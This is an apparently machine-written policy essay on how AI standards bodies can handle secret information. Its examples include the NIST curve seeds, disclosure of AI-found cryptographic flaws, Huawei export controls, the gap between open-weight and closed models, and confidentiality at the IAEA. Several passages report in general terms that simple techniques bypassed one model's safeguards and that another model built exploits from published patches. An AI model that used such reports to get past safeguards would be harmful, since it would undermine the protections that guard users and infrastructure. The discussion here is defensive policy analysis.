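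The NSA did not explain the seeds. According to the usual story, retold in Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), an employee called Jerry Solinas had hashed a joke along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise" and then forgotten the exact words. Most specialists trusted the curves anyway, but others were suspicious. Cook (2026) thinks they had some reason to be, given what the NSA had done with Dual_EC_DRBG (*Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*).

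In October 2026 Anthropic announced that an internal Claude model had found how the seeds for the NIST elliptic curves were generated. They came from an ordinary random-number generator that somebody had started from a computer's clock in 1997 and 1998. Valsorda (2026), who had offered a prize for the solution three years earlier, wrote his own version of the program and confirmed the result in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*.

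This makes a backdoor very implausible, because it means the NSA had little choice of seeds. Even if the agency could have started the clock at any of the roughly 63 million seconds in two years, and used any of the first 16 suitable seeds that followed, it would have had only about a billion options, or 30 bits of freedom. The most worrying technique proposed relied on 70 bits, about a trillion times as many options. But the program produces roughly twice as many valid seeds as the NSA published, and Valsorda could find no good explanation for which ones the agency left out.

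Publishing the S-box rules would have revealed a valuable attack, so IBM and the NSA had a reason to hide them. Explaining how the curve seeds were chosen would have revealed nothing sensitive, and a short note written in 1998 would have prevented 26 years of speculation. Without one, outsiders had to guess, and they wrongly suspected the curves of having a backdoor like the one in Dual_EC_DRBG. Anyone who now contributes a number to an AI standard could easily avoid this problem by recording how they chose it. For instance, an institute that draws secret test questions at random from a larger pool can publish how it draws them without publishing the questions.

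### The cryptography dispute of December 2026

By then AI companies were finding weaknesses in cryptography themselves, and they did not always keep them secret. In July 2026 Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack that significantly weakened a signature scheme called HAWK. NIST was still evaluating HAWK for a future standard, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*. No working system relied on HAWK, so criminals could not use the attack, and NIST learned of it while it could still reject the scheme.

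Other findings concerned cryptography already in use. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling the NSA and CAISI since the summer about unexpectedly fast progress. The companies had not broken the main encryption systems but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Trump administration asked them to pause the work. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China would steal it.

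On 2 December the NSA and two other federal bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. They said there was no "immediate and widespread threat", but in a separate notice the same day, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat", as The Rupture Brief reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026). These statements could both be true, because the NSA was writing for the owners of classified networks, whose information must stay secret for decades, and it warned that adversaries were already storing encrypted messages to read later.

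The NSA also told those owners to find and remove several encryption methods, including some common on websites and in cryptocurrencies, and again withheld at least some of its reasons. It did not say that any of the methods was broken, according to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*.

The next day the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research. According to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the agency wanted a small team working closely with it to do any further research.

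Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) replied in a joint statement on 5 December, confirming that each had found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They said they had consulted the government about what to disclose and when. They would not publish their methods or the exact dates, and they did not name any affected algorithm. They also said they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks. They did not mention the request or announce a pause. On 8 December the NSA disputed the press reports and said it was not slowing AI, as Barrett reported in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (2026). It is therefore still unclear whether any company stopped work.

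Anthropic and OpenAI now intend to move their own systems to *post-quantum cryptography*, new standards designed to resist quantum computers, by mid-2027 instead of several years later. The federal deadlines for important systems are 2030 and 2031. Outsiders can't see the evidence the two companies have seen, but they can tell from these plans that the companies are in a hurry.

People can follow this advice without knowing the reason for it because they have something safer to move to. NIST chose the post-quantum standards in an open competition, so nobody has to take the NSA's word for their quality, though the competition doesn't guarantee that they will last. In late November, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on structured lattices, the mathematics behind some of these schemes, and said the results "lower our long-term confidence" in them. It showed the work to outside cryptographers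 and the government first, then published it, so any committee can judge it.

Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, supports careful disclosure when a discovery threatens systems in use, since their owners need time to respond, but she opposes slowing the research itself (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She argues that people trust a cipher because many experts have tried and failed to break it, and that nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. She discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, although her argument doesn't depend on them.

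DES partly contradicts her claim about containment, because IBM and the NSA kept differential cryptanalysis secret for about 16 years. Secrecy is less likely to last that long now. Anthropic and OpenAI found their weaknesses independently and within months of each other, so a third laboratory could plausibly do the same. A pause in the United States would delay American defenders but not that laboratory. Intelligence officials are right that a thief could obtain the results sooner, but this is a better argument for guarding the results than for not producing them.

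### Huawei and the export rules

Export controls have also damaged standards, sometimes for years after governments relaxed the controls. In the 1990s American companies could generally export encryption only with very short keys, so SSL, the protocol that protected web traffic, included deliberately weak options for foreign users. The US government loosened the rules around 2000, but much software kept the weak options. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could make modern browsers and websites use them.

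A later case affected the engineers who attended standards meetings. In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, and 68 of its affiliates on its *Entity List*. Anyone who wants to send a listed company goods, software or technology covered by American export rules needs a licence, and "technology" includes technical information that an engineer says aloud. Huawei was then one of the most active companies in writing standards for 5G mobile networks, so American engineers were often in meetings with its staff.

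Nobody ordered the Americans to stay silent, and export law does not restrict published information, which includes many standards documents. But much of the work on standards happens in small drafting groups, private emails and conversations over coffee. If a Huawei engineer asked why a proposed design would fail, the answer might count as published information or as an illegal export, depending on who else could attend the meeting and whether anyone put the slides online.

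A cautious company will keep quiet even when speaking is almost certainly legal. Suppose its lawyers see a 1 per cent chance that an answer breaks the law, and a violation would cost $10 million in fines and lost business. The expected cost of answering is then $100,000. If winning the technical argument is worth $50,000, the company will tell its engineer not to answer.

Some organisations overreacted at first. The IEEE, an engineering association that also writes the Wi-Fi standards, stopped employees of the Chinese company Huawei from reviewing papers for its journals, but reversed the decision within days, after the Commerce Department clarified the rules. American trade groups complained that engineers were avoiding discussions with Huawei or had stopped speaking in meetings. These groups wanted looser rules, and their complaints don't show how many contributions were lost. Still, the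 restrictions could plausibly have increased Huawei's influence over standards, because they limited what Americans could tell Huawei but left Huawei free to speak.

### The standards exemption

The Commerce Department took several attempts to fix the problem.

| Date | What the department allowed |
|---|---|
| May 2019 | A temporary licence covered work with Huawei on 5G standards in recognised bodies |
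| August 2019 | The department renewed the licence without the part on 5G standards, and issued general advice on what the law prohibited |
| June 2020 | Companies could share certain technology with Huawei and its listed affiliates, without a licence, to develop standards |
| September 2022 | The exemption covered everyone on the Entity List, and included software and some encryption technology |
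| July 2024 | The exemption no longer depended on whether the recipient was on the Entity List |

The 2020 rule came 13 months after Huawei's listing. The department said it did not want the listing to keep American companies out of important standards work. The rule allowed sharing only in bodies with open, consensus-based procedures, and only for technology under light export controls or none beyond the general rules. Sharing more sensitive technology still required a licence.

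The 2020 rule also applied only to Huawei and its affiliates. In October 2019 the department had listed several Chinese AI companies, including the facial recognition companies SenseTime and Megvii. Under the 2020 rule, an American engineer could explain a technical point to a Huawei delegate but might need a licence to explain it to someone from SenseTime in the same room. The department took almost three years after listing the AI companies to remove that difference, and a committee working on a standard for frontier AI could finish a draft, or give up, in less time.

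The exemption would probably cover a delegate who explains how to score a cyber test. It is less certain to cover one who describes how a model's safeguards fail, particularly if the government has placed that model under export controls, as it did with two of Anthropic's models in June 2026. The exemption is also meant for standards that will be made public. If drafters put a threshold in a confidential annex because governments consider it sensitive, the drafters' lawyers would have to check whether the exemption still applied.

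## What can be shared safely, and how long does secrecy protect the rest?

American engineers had to guess which facts export law allowed them to share with Huawei's staff, and some apparently said nothing to them. Delegates who discuss frontier AI will also have to guess unless someone works out which kinds of information are harmful to share. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) starts to address this by examining what rival states, chiefly the United States and China, would risk by working together on AI safety.

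### Four kinds of joint work

Bucknall and colleagues look for three kinds of harm from joint work. First, it may advance dangerous capabilities, since some methods that make a model safer also make it more useful. A leading state will worry especially that its rival gains more. Second, it may expose sensitive information, including secrets that have little to do with AI. For example, researchers estimating what an AI-assisted attack would do to a country's networks have to know where those networks are weak. Third, it may let a partner do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in software both sides will use.

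They apply these tests to four areas of research.

| Area | What it covers | Main risks |
|---|---|---|
| Verification mechanisms | Ways to confirm a claim, such as how much computing power a training run used | Inspectors may learn about hardware and its weaknesses; a partner may build in a way to cheat |
| Protocols | Agreed procedures, including safety frameworks and standards | States may push for rules that favour their own companies |
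| Infrastructure | Shared computers and research software | A partner may use them to build harmful systems, or tamper with them |
| Evaluations | Tests of what a model can do and how safe it is | Test techniques may improve a rival's models; some tests draw on military or security secrets |

Bucknall and colleagues judge verification and protocols to be easier to cooperate on than infrastructure and evaluations. Verification mostly confirms claims both sides already know about, and protocols consist of common knowledge written down. Infrastructure is harder because shared computers can run almost anything. Evaluations are risky because testers looking for a model's upper limit have to find ways to improve its performance. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and developers later built the same idea into their products. A precise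 test of a dangerous ability also lets anyone trying to build that ability measure their progress.

Standards count as protocols, which rank among the safer areas for sharing, but only as long as they codify common knowledge. The score at which a model becomes dangerous isn't common knowledge, so a committee that wants to set a cyber threshold has to use evaluation results, which belong to one of the areas where sharing safely is harder.

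Many useful standards avoid this problem. Rival states could agree on what counts as an AI incident and what a report of one should contain. They could also agree on requirements for protecting model weights without describing anyone's actual defences. An ISO standard already sets requirements for cryptographic equipment in this way, and each country builds its own equipment.

The risk of sharing varies a lot within each of the four areas. Inspect, the British institute's free software for running tests, reveals nothing about any particular model. A shared test for false or biased answers is also fairly harmless, but a joint cyber test of an unreleased model is riskier. It therefore makes more sense to sort information by what it would reveal than by research field.

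The ranking is also a judgement not based on measurements, and it covers risks without weighing benefits. Bucknall and colleagues say that states shouldn't necessarily avoid the harder areas. This qualification matters to standard setters because the numbers they lack are mostly evaluation results.

### Locks for nuclear weapons

States have shared safety technology with an enemy before. A *permissive action link* is a coded lock that prevents a nuclear weapon from being armed until someone enters the right code. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered these locks for American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO forces, partly to stop anyone who seized a weapon from using it.

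American officials wanted the Soviet Union to have locks too, because an unauthorised Soviet launch could kill as many Americans as a deliberate one. John McNaughton, a senior Defense Department lawyer, described the American precautions in a public speech that December. Bucknall and colleagues, drawing on a 2024 study by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, say that the United States shared basic designs with the Soviet Union. It could do so because the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive facts about the weapons.

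The United States withheld the codes and the detailed engineering, which might have helped someone bypass a lock. Later locks were harder to share because engineers built them more deeply into the warhead, so explaining how a lock worked also meant explaining part of the bomb. According to press accounts, American officials considered offering the technology to Pakistan after 2001 but decided against it, mainly for legal reasons. The Pakistanis also worried that an American lock might contain a hidden switch that disabled the weapon.

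AI safeguards can be divided in a similar way. A developer can explain that a second model reads every answer and blocks those that would help with an attack, without revealing which attacks the second model misses. The comparison is imperfect because a method that makes a chatbot more reliable also helps a competitor sell one, whereas a lock did not make a Soviet missile more powerful.

### Who should hear first about a dangerous capability?

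People who find software flaws customarily tell the maker privately, give it time to fix them, and then publish. A June 2024 proposal, *coordinated disclosure of dual-use capabilities*, would extend this custom to the abilities of AI models.

Under the proposal, anyone who discovers a dangerous ability is a "finder". Most finders would be AI developers, government testers or independent researchers. They would report to a coordinator inside the US government, either voluntarily or because the law required it. The coordinator would sort the reports and pass the serious ones to "defenders", mainly government agencies organised into working groups by type of risk. AI developers and other companies that could help would also hear early. The public would hear later, so that defenders had as much time as possible.

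Suppose a developer finds, before release, that its model can break into the control systems of water companies. It tells the coordinator, who alerts the agency that protects infrastructure. The agency and the developer can then use the model to find the weak systems and repair them before anyone else has access to it. This works less well for software that is already public. If somebody improves a free biological design tool so that it helps design pathogens, nobody can delay its release, and governments can only follow its progress and prepare countermeasures.

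The proposal built partly on reporting rules in an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. Companies nevertheless followed a similar sequence in 2026, telling the government about weaknesses in cryptography before they told the public. Because the coordinator would belong to a single country, foreign users of a vulnerable product would remain exposed until American officials decided to warn them.

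Standards bodies have no role in this sequence, but it would be easy to give them one. Once defenders had finished, the coordinator could tell a drafting committee how many serious reports it had received and how the models involved had scored on common tests. If most of the reports concerned models that scored above 60, the committee would have good evidence for where to set a cyber threshold, and no attacker would learn which products had been vulnerable.

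### How far behind are the open models?

A secret about what AI can do loses most of its value once anybody can download a model that does the same thing. The time it takes the best open-weight models to match the best closed ones therefore gives a rough idea of how long such a secret is worth keeping.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap between open and closed models in days, using an index of general ability. The gap is the number of days since a publicly available closed model first matched the open model's score. When the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the model was 64 days behind. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because the gap grows every day until a better open model appears.

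AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares models' cyber ability on 70 short tasks and on simulated break-ins, one of which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models released four months earlier, and on the 32-step attack it matched one released nearly seven months earlier. In the US, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) likens the model's cyber ability to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months before it, in line with the shorter gap.

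The research group Epoch AI estimates both gaps. Its *Open-weight models* gives the average gap in general ability, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3. The most recent test, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), compares an open model from November with a closed one from June.

| Source | What it measures | Gap |
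|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best open model (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best American open model (Amazon Ergo) | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber, GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Simulated break-ins, Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months |

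Some of these figures may understate how long secrecy lasts. They measure the gap from a closed model's public release, but its developer knew about its abilities earlier. If a developer tests a model in March and releases it in May, and an open model catches up in September, the measured gap is four months but the secret lasted six. Public benchmarks may also overstate open models' abilities, because the models' developers can train on the questions. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of 4 to 6 months on those with public questions but 8 to 10 months on those with private ones.

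However, secrecy works against a rival state for less time than the table suggests. Criminals without a frontier model have to wait until they can download one, but Moonshot had Kimi K3.1 Pro before it published the weights, and the Chinese government could presumably have asked to see it then. Chinese companies are also not obliged to keep publishing weights. If they stopped, criminals would have to wait longer, but the Chinese government would not.

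ISO's three ballots take eight months, longer than any gap in the table. So if a delegate shares a newly released model's cyber score at the first ballot, anyone will probably be able to download an equally capable model before the standard appears. This greatly weakens the case for withholding average scores.

### Theft and rediscovery

Secrets can also get out sooner than their holders expect. In early 2023 an intruder copied discussions of OpenAI's technology from its internal messaging system, and the public learned of it only when the New York Times reported it in 2024. In January 2026 a jury convicted a former Google engineer of economic espionage for copying confidential files about the company's AI computers. He began copying them in 2022, and Google didn't notice until late 2023. Neither case involved a model's weights, but the known cases probably understate the problem because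 successful thefts can go undetected. If a company's security is poor, a foreign spy may still obtain a result that the company withholds from a standards committee.

Other people may also discover the same thing independently. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, devised a new kind of encryption in 1973, and the agency kept it secret. Three researchers in the United States invented the same method, now called RSA, and published it in 1977. GCHQ didn't reveal Cocks's work until 1997, but secrecy had protected the method for only four years.

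Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied about 200 secret software flaws in 2017 and estimated that outsiders rediscover 5.7 per cent of such a collection within a year. In another study that year, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris estimated 15 to 20 per cent. At these rates, outsiders would find between 3 and 11 of 100 flaws kept secret for six months.

The 2017 rates describe human researchers, and AI has almost certainly raised those rates. When several companies run similar models on the same code, they are likely to find many of the same flaws. OpenAI and Anthropic each found cryptographic weaknesses, independently and within months of each other. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that researchers could already find many of the same bugs as Anthropic's restricted Mythos model without using it.

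This is the basis of the *argument from rediscovery*, which holds that if attackers will soon find something anyway, secrecy mostly hurts the people who would have used the warning to prepare. Uren (2026) takes a similar view of access to the models themselves in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*. He agrees with the cyber agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand that nobody can now restrict powerful hacking tools to well-meaning users, so organisations need to prepare.

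The argument is much stronger for general facts than for particular ones. Several laboratories will notice that models have become good at breaking into computers. They are less likely to find the exact wording that defeats one company's safeguards, especially if the company fixes the flaw within a week. The argument also assumes that the delay has little value, and defenders of secrecy can best respond by disputing that assumption.

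### Are a few months enough?

A few months of restricted access can be very useful if defenders use them well. Anthropic gave Mythos only to selected organisations at first, and *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that those organisations used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, released that August, can also build complete attacks by itself, and simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which has an interest in showing that restricted release works and that a competitor's model is unsafe. Even so, attackers who downloaded GLM-5.3 could not exploit flaws that had already been repaired.

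Chinese developers have tried much shorter delays. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it strengthened the safeguards and let chosen security partners use the model, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Moonshot waited 11 days between launching Kimi K3.1 Pro and publishing its weights. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes Moonshot's unusually frank account of how it measured and reduced the model's ability to write working attacks. AISI still found the model comparable to Mythos 5 in simulated break-ins, so the reduction was at best partial. But the account shows that a developer can publish how it measures a dangerous ability without giving others that ability.

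The value of a head start depends on how fast people fix the flaws they find. Suppose there are 10,000 flaws and maintainers can fix 2,000 a month. Fixing them all would take five months, so if attackers got a comparable model after three, 4,000 flaws would still be open. In practice, the speed of repair varies. A browser company can issue a fix in days, while a hospital may run old equipment that nobody dares to update.

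Publishing a fix can also reveal the flaw it repairs. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested GLM-5.3 on repairs that Mozilla had published for its Firefox browser but not yet delivered to users. The model used the repairs to find the flaws and built attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each. Secrecy therefore has to last until users have the update, and the time between publishing a repair and delivering it should be as short as possible.

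A wave of serious software flaws in October 2026 put these arrangements under pressure. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, cites reports that cyberattack responders were strained, and takes this as a sign that the system was working. That seems fair, although a working system can still be understaffed. Months of warning appear to help a lot with well-run software, but much less with other software.

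A few months of secrecy help even less in biology. GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading closed models on both biological and cyber tasks, and it refused none of the dual-use biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI set it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Immunity to a new pathogen can't be sent out like a software update. Vaccines and better screening of DNA orders take much longer than a few months, so developers have good reason to keep laboratory procedures secret indefinitely, even if the secrecy is imperfect.

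### What to share, and with whom

This evidence makes it possible to sort the kinds of information that a standard might draw on, from test methods to model weights.

| Information | Who should get it | What drafters need |
|---|---|---|
| Test methods | Everyone, except for dangerous questions and new ways of improving a model's performance | Scoring rules, tools, time and number of tries |
| Aggregate results | Everyone, for released models; a few people in confidence, for unreleased ones | Averages from several models |
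| Capability thresholds | Everyone | The number and the reasons for it |
| Details of dangerous results | Those who can repair the problem | Nothing |
| Safeguard weaknesses | Everyone, for failure rates; the developer and those at risk, for the inputs | Failure rates |
| Access to the model | Assessors, in confidence | Nothing, although checking compliance may require it |
| Training methods and weights | Nobody outside, unless the developer chooses to publish | Nothing |

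The case for publishing aggregate results is strong because testers already do it. CAISI and AISI publish scores for Chinese models, and Fasano and colleagues published failure rates for Z.ai's safeguards. These examples show that testers can publish useful figures without disclosing the attacks. But the testers had less to lose than Z.ai did, so their openness is weak evidence of how willing a holder of sensitive information would be to publish.

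It is harder to judge whether techniques for improving a model's performance are safe to share. A standard has to specify how testers work, but the testers' best techniques might also help a rival. Drafters can get most of what they need by specifying the number of tries, the computing budget and a set of techniques that are already public. Developers would keep their newest techniques secret, and the standard would need a safety margin because a real attacker might have better techniques than the ones it specifies.

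Thresholds are worth publishing even though foreign intelligence services may learn something from them. A developer can't design safeguards to meet a threshold it hasn't seen, and an attacker gains very little from knowing that the limit is, say, 60 rather than 70.

Scores from unreleased models are the hardest case because they are both useful to drafters and sensitive. A committee could ask for them six months late, when open models will often have caught up. The delay would remove most of the danger in cyber but not in biology, where even an old result may point to a procedure that should stay secret. The committee would also have to set the threshold without evidence from the newest models. If it can't accept the delay, it needs someone it trusts to see the scores in confidence.

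## Can an international body be trusted with secret technical information?

A standards committee that needs scores from unreleased models could ask an international organisation to examine the models in confidence and vouch for the result. States already give such organisations secrets about nuclear plants, chemical factories and war crimes, though often reluctantly.

In the 1990s the United States helped set up and fund a tribunal for war crimes in the former Yugoslavia, but at first refused to hand over intelligence that linked senior leaders to the atrocities. It had some reason for caution, because when Germany released drone photographs of mass graves, Serbian forces went back and scattered the evidence. After the tribunal adopted rules to protect confidential material, American officials shared much more, which helped prosecutors indict Slobodan Milošević, Yugoslavia's president.

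### The disclosure dilemma

In *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020), the political scientists Carnegie and Carson use the tribunal to introduce what they call the *disclosure dilemma*. A state or company faces it only when disclosure would bring both a benefit and a cost. The *incrimination benefit* is that the information would expose a rival's breach of the rules or clear the holder's own name. The *adaptation cost* is the harm that follows when others learn the information and change their behaviour in response.

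Adaptation costs have two main sources. One is that disclosure can expose intelligence methods. After the United States published photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, an internal American memo warned that the Soviets would now know "exactly what mistakes to avoid". In 1978 American officials had clear signs that Pakistan had misled them about its nuclear weapons programme. They kept quiet even though going public would have made it easier to punish Pakistan.

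The other source is the exposure of commercial information. In a trade dispute over shipbuilding, South Korea refused to reveal its shipyards' input costs because competitors could use the figures. The European Union couldn't tell whether South Korea withheld them because they were sensitive or because they proved the EU's case.

Carnegie and Carson argue that removing the sensitive details and publishing the rest usually fails. Others often need those details. A court, for example, cannot convict anyone on a summary. A government that publishes only its conclusion is also asking people to trust a party with a stake in the outcome. Telling only close allies doesn't solve the problem either, because the United States might trust Britain and Australia with raw intelligence about a nuclear programme, but it also needs the votes of countries such as Ghana and Estonia.

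Standards drafters can work with averages, so they need less detail than a court does. But they still have to decide whether to believe an average that a developer calculated itself.

### A vault instead of a conveyor belt

Scholars have usually valued international organisations for spreading information. Carnegie and Carson argue that an organisation can obtain more secrets by keeping them confidential than by passing everything on, because holders share less when they expect their rivals to see whatever they submit.

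An international body can use secret technical information without publishing it. A state or company gives the sensitive material to a few authorised staff, who store it securely. The body's experts check it against other sources, and the body then publishes its conclusions but not the sensitive details. To do this it needs a *confidentiality system*, meaning the rules, staff vetting and secure handling that keep the material from spreading. It also needs a reputation for impartial technical judgement, because most members will never see the evidence.

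Sharing information with a confidential body can be worthwhile even if there is some chance of a leak. In the earlier example of ten states, the holder would gain 2 units from a better standard and lose 5 by sharing its information. If it tells only a confidential body, it loses the 5 only if the information leaks. With a 10 per cent chance of a leak, the expected loss is 0.5, so sharing leaves the holder 1.5 ahead. Sharing stays worthwhile until the chance of a leak reaches 40 per cent. If the holder would lose 50 units from a leak, that limit falls to 4 per cent.

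Carnegie and Carson's interviews with officials fit this reasoning. One official said members expected a few states known for cyber espionage to get into some of his organisation's systems. Members kept using the systems, which still protected the information from everyone else. Carnegie and Carson found that leaks were generally rare in the organisations they studied, and that small bodies with narrow tasks kept secrets better than large ones.

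Governments could instead let an international body collect sensitive information itself, but they rarely do. They fear that it would use this power against them. Such a body also has no territory or laws of its own, so it can hardly force a company like Boeing to open its files.

### How strong is the evidence?

*Sensitive Information in Global Governance* (Carnegie and Carson, 2020) examined a sample of 106 international organisations and found that almost half had some process for protecting sensitive information. The International Monetary Fund, for example, classifies documents about banks at three levels. This count shows that states find such systems acceptable, but it doesn't measure how well they work.

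The main test of whether an international body's protections for secret information work is a study of nuclear weapons programmes, *The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson, 2019). The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear plants to check that nobody is diverting material to weapons. Before the 1990s it mostly verified what states declared. After the Gulf War of 1991 revealed that Iraq had hidden a weapons programme, the agency began to accept intelligence from its members and got better at protecting it. Carnegie and Carson compared the periods before and after this change and found that members shared more intelligence once the agency could protect it better, and that there were then fewer suspected nuclear facilities.

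Their theory also implies that better secrecy should mainly increase reports about rivals, because a state has good reason to report a rival's secret plant but little reason to report an ally's. This prediction helps separate the effect of the reforms from that of the end of the Cold War, which happened at about the same time and made many kinds of cooperation easier.

The evidence is still limited. The book version has 14 country case studies, eight of which end by 1991. Of the six that continue, Israel and Pakistan were American partners, so the main tests of whether members shared more about rivals are Iran, Libya, North Korea and Syria. The number of suspected facilities also fell for other reasons. Israel bombed Syria's suspected reactor in 2007, and Libya gave up its programme in 2003 after secret talks with Britain and the United States.

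Secret disclosures are also hard to count. Carnegie and Carson used files from the CIA, the IAEA and several archives, many of them American. Such files probably reveal more about older disclosures than recent ones, and more about American practice than Russian or Chinese practice. The bias toward older disclosures would, if anything, hide some of the increase after 1991, so it doesn't undermine the main finding.

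Trade disputes are more like AI standard setting because the secrets belong to companies. During the dispute over subsidies to Boeing and Airbus, the World Trade Organization (WTO) strengthened its protection of business secrets. Carnegie and Carson report that governments then submitted more commercially sensitive information, and that trade grew in the industries where such information matters most. However, governments in WTO disputes have a strong reason to submit their companies' figures, because they may lose the case without them. A committee drafting a voluntary standard can't apply that kind of pressure.

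### What suppliers of secrets gain

Carnegie and Carson accept that confidentiality has drawbacks, chiefly that it gives influence to states with secrets to share. Nobody can make a state share what it knows, and others usually can't tell what it has withheld. By choosing what to share, it can therefore direct an organisation's attention towards its rivals without saying anything false.

The United States gives the IAEA more intelligence than any other member. According to *Briefly Noted* (2021), a book review in Ethics & International Affairs, this has led the agency to examine countries such as Iran more closely and American allies such as Pakistan less closely. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect, because Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the agency therefore has much less authority there than in Iran, regardless of what intelligence it receives.

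An AI body would have the same problem. Suppose the American government gave it detailed tests of Chinese open-weight models but nothing about unreleased American ones. Even if every figure were accurate, the resulting standard could be stricter on the features of Chinese models. Carnegie and Carson suggest that an organisation can keep its reputation by judging fairly whatever it receives, even if its members supply an unbalanced selection. That may be enough for judging whether one country broke a rule, but it is less convincing for setting a threshold, which depends on which models are in the sample.

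Secrecy makes an organisation harder to hold to account, since its members can't check its reasoning. Staff who depend on a few states for evidence may also hesitate to offend them.

### Nuclear secrets and other people's intelligence

The IAEA protects the secrets of the plants it inspects partly by not collecting them. Its standard agreements require it to request only the information it needs and to protect commercial and industrial secrets. A state can keep especially sensitive design documents on its own premises and let inspectors read them there. It can also object to particular inspectors. An additional agreement, introduced in 1997, allows *managed access*, which means inspection under agreed limits that hide whatever is irrelevant to the inspection's purpose.

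Intelligence from other states is harder to handle, but the International Atomic Energy Agency needs it. *International Verification and Intelligence* (Acton, 2014) explains that intelligence services are better at finding the first signs of secret activity, but only international inspectors have the legitimacy to visit a site and settle the matter. In February 1993, for instance, the agency showed its board American satellite photographs of a North Korean nuclear site. The board demanded access, and the next month North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

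*Intel Inside* (Hibbs, 2012) describes how hard it is to check intelligence that governments share. A government may reduce a photograph's quality before handing it over, to hide how good its cameras are, but this also makes the picture harder to authenticate. The IAEA's director general often makes the final judgement. In 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei concluded that intelligence about a revived Iraqi nuclear programme was not genuine. In 2011 his successor, Yukiya Amano, judged that intelligence about Iranian weapons work was authentic, and published the findings. An organisation that sometimes rejects intelligence from powerful members is more credible when it accepts it.

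In November 2012 the Associated Press published a leaked graph that appeared to show Iranian calculations about a nuclear explosion. Hibbs thinks the IAEA had probably already seen and assessed it. The graph was leaked by officials of a country critical of Iran, so the agency's safes and passwords could not have prevented the leak. The leak still damaged the agency, because Iran used it to argue that Western countries were turning inspections into espionage.

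Russia had similar complaints. It wanted member states to formally approve the agency's new methods, which its diplomats called "intelligence-driven". The Carnegie Endowment (2012), a think tank, estimated that perhaps a dozen states, led by Russia, would not endorse the agency's plans for further changes. These states worried that the agency might rely on bad intelligence they could not examine, not that it would leak secrets. That danger grows as an organisation gets better at keeping secrets.

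In May 2025 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) said it had conclusive evidence that Iran had collected and analysed highly confidential agency documents. In June Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. Iranian politicians accused the IAEA of passing secrets to Israel, and Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Nobody has publicly proved the accusation, but a suspected leak can be enough to make an inspected state stop cooperating.

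### What chemical inspectors are not allowed to see

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, applies to thousands of private chemical plants, so its negotiators had to consider trade secrets. It requires the organisation that enforces it to "take every precaution" to protect confidential information about civil and military sites (quoted in Carnegie and Carson). The organisation sorts documents into three levels of sensitivity, and its staff sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave. But under the convention, the organisation is not liable if an employee breaks these rules, so a company that loses a trade secret this way can't claim compensation from it.

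Any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another member's territory. The inspected state must let the inspectors in, but it can manage what they see. Several ways of doing this have rough equivalents in AI testing.

| Limit on chemical inspectors | Possible equivalent for an AI assessor |
|---|---|
| Staff cover sensitive equipment and log off computers | The assessor can question the model but not open its training code |
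| Instruments report only whether listed chemicals are present | The test reports only whether the model completed agreed tasks |
| Inspectors choose a random share of the buildings | The assessor chooses a random share of stored test records |
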